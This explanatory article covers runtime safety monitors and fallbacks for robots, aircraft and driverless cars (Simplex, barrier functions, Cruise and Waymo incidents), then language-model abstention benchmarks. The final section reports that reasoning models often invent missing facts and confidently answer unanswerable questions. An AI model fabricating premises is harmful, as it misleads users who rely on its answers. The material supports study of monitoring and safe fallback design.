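*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort lists: a fast one that nobody has proved correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from adding or deleting items, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

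Often nobody can say whether a particular steering angle is correct, so the Simplex architecture checks only where a robot's command would lead. A decision module predicts the state that would follow from the high-performance controller's next command. If the simple, verified controller could recover from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise, the verified controller takes over.

Suppose a car's verified controller does nothing but brake, at *a* = 6 m/s². From speed *v*, it needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is 33 metres at 20 m/s. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres first. The recoverable set therefore consists of the states in which the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle satisfies

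*d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/12,

or 43.3 metres at 20 m/s. If the car is 45 metres from a parked lorry and the module checks ten times a second, the car will be only 43 metres away at the next check. The module must therefore switch now, although the car could still stop in time from where it is.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight software, which is new and complex, should keep the aircraft within the limits of a simpler secondary controller. This controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years.

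Few machines have a recoverable set as simple as the car's. Foo explains in slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* that Sha's method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that the verified controller always reduces. If every state below some value of this function is within the machine's safety limits, the controller can keep the machine among those states. The method looks for the largest such ellipsoidal region.

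An ellipsoid can leave out many recoverable states. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, the position and velocity of a damped weight on a spring must both stay between −1 and 1. Their ellipse covers only about 69% of the square of allowed states, and they note that they could have used a larger region. A Simplex system with this ellipse would sometimes switch to the fallback controller when there was no danger.

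The decision module can instead simulate the verified controller from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a parked car, an aircraft circling clear of obstacles or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. This method suits complicated machines better, but long simulations are more sensitive to errors. If the fallback controller can't find a safe path, the machine can follow the last one the controller found.

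A fallback controller also has to restore safety quickly. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that existing design methods set no deadline for recovery, so they guarantee safety only eventually, and only from a small region of states. The paper proposes controllers that recover within a deadline from the largest possible region.

### Changing an action only as much as needed

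A Simplex switch can turn full acceleration into full braking in an instant, which is unpleasant for passengers and wears out the machine. A safety filter built on a *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually. The function *h*(*x*) is positive when the state *x* is inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter permits an action only if

d*h*/d*t* + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* would change under that action, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. If *α*(*h*) = *κh*, then *h* can fall by at most a fraction *κ* of its current value per second. It can fall quickly far from the edge, slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge itself, so the machine never leaves the set. To qualify as a control barrier function, *h* must leave at least one permitted action in every state in the set.

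For many machines, the motion follows an equation of the form d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the action. The inequality then becomes

∇*h* · *f*(*x*) + ∇*h* · *g*(*x*)*u* + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0,

which is linear in *u*. The filter chooses the permitted action that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_desired‖², so it leaves a safe action unchanged and moves an unsafe one no further than necessary.

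For the car, ignoring the brakes' delay, *h* = *d* − *v*²/12. The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/6. With *κ* = 0.5, the inequality simplifies to

*u* ≤ −6 + 3*h*/*v*.

The table shows the limit at 20 m/s, and what the filter does if the main controller tries to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration | Filter's output |
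|---|---|---|---|
| 93 m | 60 | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 73 m | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 53 m | 20 | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 33 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

If the main controller were already braking at 4 m/s² at 53 metres, the filter would change nothing. A larger *κ* delays the intervention but makes it more abrupt. With *κ* = 2, the car may still accelerate at up to 6 m/s² at 53 metres, and the filter does not block acceleration completely until 43 metres.

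The filter needs no information about how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people can run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet. Checking every program in advance would take too long, so the laboratory uses barrier functions to prevent collisions.

### Neural Simplex

Because the main controller doesn't have to be verified, it can be a neural network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, combines a high-performance controller, such as one trained by trial and error, with a conventional fallback controller. But in the traditional Simplex design, the verified controller keeps running the robot after a switch, so a single bad output from the network can end the mission.

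In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to the network once it is safe to do so and retrain the network in the meantime. They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.2 metres to stop. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus 0.01 metres to allow for the gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The fallback stops the rover, turns it in a safe direction and drives on. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

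While the fallback drives, a simulator computes what the network's commands would have done. Retraining heavily penalizes each command that would have taken the robot out of the recoverable set. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates over those runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, ending a run if the fallback would have had to take over.

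| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Needed the fallback | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Midway through retraining, the network needed the fallback less often but ran out of time more often, so some of the early gain in safety was a trade-off against finishing the task. Training and testing also used the same obstacles, so these results are weak evidence of how the rover would do on new terrain.

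A fallback can hinder learning if it hides the network's mistakes. Phan and colleagues tested this by training networks to balance a pole. When the system replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement, the resulting networks produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When the system instead penalised the network for its own action, the resulting networks produced no unrecoverable actions. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless favours retraining on the fallback's actions, because this needs no simulator. In that paper, the network has already completed its initial training and retraining reuses the old examples, which may be why the method works.

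Some fallbacks can only prevent further harm. Phan and colleagues tested an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback switches off the insulin pump but can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so it has to act before an overdose. With a deliberately undertrained network, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs. After the network was retrained on these runs, the fallback did not have to take over in any of the remaining 9,600.

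### Runtime assurance in aviation

In aviation, *runtime assurance* means monitoring a controller and overriding it when necessary. The controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots.

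Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates its recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with a terrain map. It takes over when the path comes too close to the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists its requirements in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions." Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and then it can't protect them. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to do so.

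To find out how late the system could act, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers did not count a takeover as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can select a mode with smaller safety margins for low-level flying, which gives less protection.

Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Even if the tests were representative, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 560 recoveries fails. Commercial aviation sets a much stricter limit for the most serious failures, about one in a billion flight hours, and testing alone can't show that a system meets it. Runtime assurance is appealing because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which are usually much simpler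 than the main controller. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes this approach.

Fallbacks can conflict with each other. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone at the same time. Separate fallbacks are easier to verify, but if the system avoids the ground first, the aircraft may fly into the zone. A combined system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

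### Monitors for robots that learn from images

A braking controller needs only a distance and a speed, but a robot arm that packs groceries relies on camera images, and it can fail by crushing fruit or spilling a bag. Many such robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction directly into movements. Because no formula gives the set of images from which such a robot can recover, researchers have built monitors that learn to recognise when one of these models is failing.

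*SAFE* (2025) introduced a failure detector that uses the model's internal signals and works across many tasks. *FailureSpot* (2026) builds on it and gives the robot a failure score at every time step. The alarm threshold varies during a task because the score also rises and falls in normal runs. FailureSpot sets the threshold with a conformal method, using successful runs on familiar tasks.

Such a threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. In a made-up example, a robot succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor stops 5% of the successful runs and 75% of the failing ones.

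| | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitor | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| With monitor | 760 | 190 | 50 |

The monitor prevents 150 errors only if every alarm comes early enough, and it also blocks 40 successes. An attempt still counts as an error if the alarm comes after the glass has left the gripper. FailureSpot therefore tests the detector on unseen tasks and measures when it first reports a failure, as well as how accurate it is.

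How the robot plans can add a delay. π0, one of the three models that FailureSpot tests, plans 50 actions at a time and carries out five before planning again. At ten actions a second, a monitor that relies on new plans would get one every half second, the time the car's brakes took to respond. Some monitors look for inconsistencies where successive plans overlap, but this doesn't work for OpenVLA, another of the models, because it plans only one action at a time.

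Two newer approaches try to make monitors more useful in new conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a detector on deliberately altered situations, so that it doesn't depend on conditions staying the same. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of the robot's next action instead of waiting for a visible failure. This makes it more like the Simplex decision module, but it estimates the danger from examples and has no proof that a fallback will work.

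### Robots that ask for help

A robot that hasn't started to move can wait for a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan their next step. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are a plastic and a metal one, such a robot should ask which. KnowNo decides when to ask as follows:

1. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
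2. The model gives each option a confidence.
3. The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

As in conformal risk control, the threshold comes from labelled practice scenarios, and the guarantee holds only for new scenarios from the same source. With 399 practice scenarios and a target success rate of 75%, the threshold is the 300th-highest confidence the model gave to a correct option. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible sets of practice scenarios.

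Tasks with several steps need a stricter threshold. If three independent steps each succeed 85% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks and scores each task by the model's lowest confidence in a correct option across the steps.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. With KnowNo, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of all tasks. A simpler rule, tuned to make equally good plans, asked in every task. The high rate of requests is partly due to the test, because no model could have inferred all the missing preferences.

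In another test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target of 85%. It chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects around it and can carry out the plan, and that the person answers correctly.

Ren and colleagues then replaced the planner, an early Google model called PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which tended to choose options D and E regardless of what they said. The system's plans were still right 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. It degraded gracefully because the extra requests for help made up for the weaker planner. But the system had scenarios for calibrating the new model, and a robot that moves to an unfamiliar kitchen may have none.

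### Safety filters in a world model

Asking for help doesn't work once a bag has begun to tip. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the recoverable set to robots that work from images. It uses a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers *z* and predicts how *z* will change after an action. A classifier learns from examples which values of *z* represent a failure, such as a spilled bag.

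The system then trains a safety value *V*, which in its standard form satisfies

*V*(*z*) = min{ *ℓ*(*z*), max over actions *u* of *V*(*z*′) },

where *z*′ is the predicted next state and *ℓ*(*z*) is negative if the robot has already failed. Suppose the bag is still upright, so *ℓ* = 3, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −1. Then *V* = −1, because the robot can no longer prevent the spill, just as the car two feet from the wall can't avoid the crash. The filter has to step in before *V* reaches zero. It replaces the main controller's action with one from a second controller, trained to keep *V* high.

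Both controllers can stay the same when the user changes what counts as a failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user provide an image of what to avoid. During training, it treats images from the world model's data as possible failures, so that the filter learns to avoid whichever one the user later chooses.

These filters have no proof like the one for braking, because the safety value is only as good as the world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes an imagined sequence in which the robot enters a failure region and the world model then predicts that it jumps to a safe position. A filter trained on such predictions overestimates safety and can miss even known failures. The paper proposes a filter that also accounts for the world model's uncertainty, so that it can avoid situations where the model's predictions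 are unreliable. This helps only if the uncertainty rises in unfamiliar situations, and the experiments on confidence showed that it doesn't always.

### When the safety system is out of its range

Even the proofs for Simplex and barrier functions depend on a model of the machine and accurate measurements. In the braking example, the car switches to its fallback 43.3 metres from the obstacle and should just stop in time. Small errors can undo this:

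| What goes wrong | Speed on impact |
|---|---|
| A wet road reduces braking from 6 to 4 m/s² | 11.5 m/s |
| The sensor overestimates the distance by 5 m | 7.7 m/s |
| The monitor reacts half a second late | 11.0 m/s |

Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees are invalid when the real machine differs significantly from its dynamics model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may no longer work. Engineers can require the barrier inequality to hold for every disturbance within a chosen range, but this doesn't protect against disturbances outside that range.

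If a learned model interprets the images, the sensor error can be much larger than 5 metres. If the model misses a lorry, the filter may calculate *h* from the next object down the road and permit full acceleration. Neural Simplex avoids this problem by assuming that both controllers know the machine's full state.

Auto GCAS checks its inputs and doesn't take over if a system it relies on has failed. Without this check, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Not taking over is safe only because the aircraft usually has a conscious pilot. A robot without a pilot needs another fallback that doesn't use the faulty part.

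A learned monitor can fail in the same conditions as the controller it watches. If the lighting in a new kitchen changes the failure scores of both good and bad runs, a threshold set in the old kitchen may stop the robot constantly or never.

Designers can allow for such errors with wider margins, but these reduce performance even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the car's sensors can see 50 metres ahead. If the designers count on braking at 6 m/s², the car can travel at up to 21.7 m/s and still stop in that distance. If they count on only 4 m/s², its top speed falls to 18.1 m/s, on dry roads as well as wet ones. A car that can measure the road's grip could slow down only when grip is low, but its safety would then depend on that measurement.

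The calculations also assume that stopping is safe, which is usually true for a rover among fixed obstacles but not always for a car in traffic.

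## What has happened when driverless cars fell back on the road?

Driverless taxis have to fall back in traffic, where stopping isn't always safe. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street while pulling over after a crash. In 2025 a power cut in the same city left Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. In 2026 Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones when they should have fallen back.

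### The edge of a car's domain

A driverless car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its maker designed it to drive in, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which draw on the engineering standard SAE J3016, define what happens when a car leaves this domain or develops a fault that prevents reliable driving. Either a person takes over, or the car reaches a *minimal risk condition*, "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. To get there, the car may brake in its lane, pull over, or drive on to a better place to stop.

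The state's earlier definition, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, was "a low-risk operating condition", and did not mention stopping. The new definition requires a stop but sets no limit on the remaining risk. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes four years of pushing for such a limit in SAE J3016. Under that standard, a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over, while a level 4 car must manage its own fallback. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

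To put driverless cars into service, a company must also satisfy California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. It must list the common conditions its cars can't handle reliably, which might include fog, black ice or construction zones, and describe how the cars react to them. It must also explain how a car will stop safely after a failure, moving a safe distance out of the active lanes "to the extent practicable", and what happens if the car loses its communication link.

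Some limits of a driverless car's domain are much easier to enforce than others. The car can use a map to avoid banned roads and a clock to avoid driving at night. To avoid construction zones, it has to recognise the cones and signs, often with the same software that it uses to drive. If that software misses a closure, the car continues as if it were still inside its domain.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

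On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The taxi slowed slightly just before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

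The taxi stopped and could have stayed there, but it then moved forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman, who survived with serious injuries. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that locates objects with laser light, and that the software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. The software was designed to pull the car over to the kerb after a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports a third error, about the car's own position.

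Pulling over is often better than staying put, because it clears the road. The car therefore had two fallbacks, and it chose between them based on a wrong judgement about the collision. Suppose blocking a lane does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 10,000. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the car should pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A classifier that is 99% sure of a side collision is not nearly sure enough to justify pulling over.

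At 7.7 mph the car covers 20 feet in 1.8 seconds. Even allowing for its slower start, it probably finished the manoeuvre before a remote worker could have understood the scene, let alone intervened.

When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, it acknowledged in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, submitted to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, that pulling over after a collision could increase the risk of injury. Cruise estimated that without its software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Road tests are unlikely to reveal a fault this rare. California now requires most companies to drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles before they put a new service on the road, and driving 50,000 miles would give at most a 0.5% chance of encountering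 such a crash.

According to Cruise, the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet.

### Many cars waiting at once

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for an answer. The assistant gives advice but doesn't drive the car.

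In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes how this arrangement broke down. For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed, so some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back to the depot.

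The commission counts a *stoppage event* when a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the area. In over 96% of them the car later continued by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

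These figures don't give an error rate. According to Waymo, some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a different dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

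The stops still did harm. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. If a table of success, fallback and error covered only the passengers' trips, it would record a long wait at a junction as a fallback, even though it was an error for the patient waiting for the ambulance.

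Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's later account. Each car did what Waymo had designed it to do, and the system failed because so many did it at the same time.

Fallbacks that happen together for a shared reason are *correlated*. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote assistants, and each car needs help 1% of the time. If the cars need help at unrelated times, about ten need it at once on average, and more than 20 need it less than 0.2% of the time. Suppose instead that the cars need help only during blackouts, which affect all of them and happen 1% of the time. The average fallback rate is the same, but during a blackout 980 cars have no assistant.

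Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but it can be very long by then. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends two requests for help per hour of driving, and the assistants can answer 600 requests an hour. The queue levels off when 300 cars are moving, because those 300 send 600 requests an hour. The other 700 wait an average of 70 minutes. If each moving car sent only one request an hour, 600 would be moving and the average wait would be 40 minutes.

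The longer the queue for assistance, the stronger the case for crossing without an answer. Suppose an unsafe crossing is as bad as blocking a junction for 1,000 minutes, and the assistant is always right. If the wait is 30 seconds, the car should ask whenever its chance of crossing unsafely is above 0.05%. If the wait is 30 minutes, it should ask only when that chance is above 3%. Waymo's confirmation checks were too cautious once its fleet had grown. The company says it set them up out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

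Besides crossing or waiting where it is, a car can pull out of traffic and wait there, but it has to move before the road fills up. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. Software that treats each car separately may not find the right order to move them in.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said that cars at dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

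The second change prevents some fallbacks but adds a risk of errors. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that no longer requests confirmation and treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive out against an officer's signal. A mistaken blackout notice would also affect every car in the region at once.

### Rules for emergencies

California's 2026 regulations require driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and, if officials ask, to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car that is stuck waiting for advice can't leave when ordered to, so a company needs a way to move its cars as well as stop them.

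Meeting the deadlines also depends on staff who may be busy. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed its answers on the emergency hotline too. City officials said the company took almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could now handle.

The regulations add a category called *vehicle immobilization* for a driverless car that stops in an active lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Most of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on. A car that blocks an ambulance for half an hour and then leaves by itself would not count either.

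Texas is also tightening its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The new rules will require licences and emergency response plans and strengthen oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### Driving on when the road is closed

A car that asks for help too often has at least noticed that something is unusual. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because they might drive past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo also temporarily halted freeway rides.

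The problem returned in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The same week, a Waymo car on a freeway appeared to try to get past a *traffic break*, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A driver who doesn't know the rule can still fall back on following the police car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break but slowing down anyway, because the officer's purpose was clear enough.

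On 20 November Waymo announced another recall, which it will fix with a software update. The recall covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. In both situations a temporary instruction overrides the usual markings and signals. The lane markings still lead into the construction site, and the traffic light may be green while an officer is signalling drivers to stop. Each feature looks normal on its own, so a monitor that detects only unfamiliar objects could miss the conflict between them.

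California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that a detour ordered by police may take a driverless lorry outside its operational design domain, and that the lorry may then need to reach a minimal risk condition. If an officer diverts traffic onto a road that a driverless car isn't allowed to use, the car can't obey without leaving its domain, so it has to stop, perhaps in front of the officer who is trying to clear the road.

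The three cars on Highway 101 also show that errors can be correlated. Cars with the same software may all misread the same closure, whereas when a human driver misses the cones, the next driver often sees them. Waymo's new alert for a rise in help requests can't detect this, because a car doesn't request help with a closure it hasn't recognised.

Stopping late is dangerous here too. At 65 mph, the car in the previous section's braking example needs about 85 metres to stop. If it recognises the closure only after passing the first cones, it may stop among the workers, and if it stops in the last open lane, the traffic behind may hit it. The best response is usually to change lanes or leave the freeway well before the closure, which requires recognising it early.

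In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. It followed four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The software drives while a person supervises, so that person is the fallback. If glare hides a pedestrian from the cameras, the system must at least detect the glare early enough for the driver to respond. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that warns its driver one second before a collision has 20 metres left, less than half the distance it needs to stop.

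### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

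The two statements are compatible. The regulations define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood that someone may suffer a severe injury, or that such an injury may get worse, if operations continue until an investigation is complete, so the DMV doesn't have to wait for a crash. The DMV had also seen the same kind of error return after an attempted fix, which is a reason to doubt a second software update until someone has tested it.

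Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else it offered it. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County. The restriction is in effect a fallback for the whole fleet. The cars had failed to recognise construction zones, one limit of their domain, so the DMV imposed a stricter limit that they can check against a map. As a result, passengers lose every freeway trip, including the great majority that would never have met a closure.

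These incidents come from a company with a good overall record. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* cites Waymo's own figure from 2025, when its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, that they had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers. Serious crashes are the most important thing to count, but the figure leaves out delayed ambulances and near misses with road workers. It is also an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it doesn't show how the cars behave in a blackout or at a closed ramp. Taking the cars off freeways may not make people safer overall, since some passengers will now travel with human drivers and some trips will move to city streets, which have more pedestrians.

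The freeway restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 300 representative closures in a row in which no car entered. Waymo already uses closed courses when it expands, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It could stage 300 closures there without endangering road workers, but the result would cover only the kinds of closure its engineers had thought to stage, and they might not have thought of a police traffic break.

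## Do language models decline questions they cannot answer?

A language model can decline in plain words, by replying "I don't know" or asking for a missing detail. Some questions leave out information that anyone would need to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions have an answer that a particular model lacks, such as the heating value of coal coke (24.8 million Btu per short ton). As models learn more facts, they should decline fewer questions like the one about coke, but they should still ask for the dog's weight.

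### Questions nobody can answer as posed

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They cover six situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. The examples in the table are invented.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What did the first letter ever lost in the post say? |
| The question assumes something false | Why did Rowland Hill abolish the postage stamp? |
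| The answer may have changed since training | How much does a first-class stamp cost today? |
| The answer depends on taste or viewpoint | What is the prettiest stamp ever issued? |
| The background lacks a necessary fact | Ann has some letters and posts five. How many are left? |
| The request itself is unclear | When does the post office close? |

Kirichenko and colleagues built three of the datasets by deleting the background from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses ignorance or uncertainty, or identifies what is missing, even if it also answers part of the question. A small language model judges each reply, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Declining every question would give perfect recall, but most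 of the abstentions in the test were appropriate.

The leading models among the 20 tested declined nearly all the questions in a dataset of questions with unknown answers, but almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) declined unanswerable questions about as well as the version with 8 billion.

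Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining from questions they could not answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on maths and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing background and then solved the completed problem. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 tokens (word fragments) to about 4,000 helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

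The Tülu 3 models offer evidence about the cause, because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell when the developers rewarded them for answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this reward favours definite answers, since it gives no credit for noticing that a problem has no solution.

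These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old, and the 24% figure rests on only two pairs. More recent evidence shows that some of the same mistakes persist. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave one answer for the whole of the UK where the rules differ between its four nations. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that current models also still accept some false premises. Neither test measures how often a current model declines an unanswerable question, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, models have improved since AbstentionBench.

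### Questions beyond a particular model

For questions that do have an answer, the most up-to-date figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test, which began with 6,000 short questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or declined. On the coke question, for example, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

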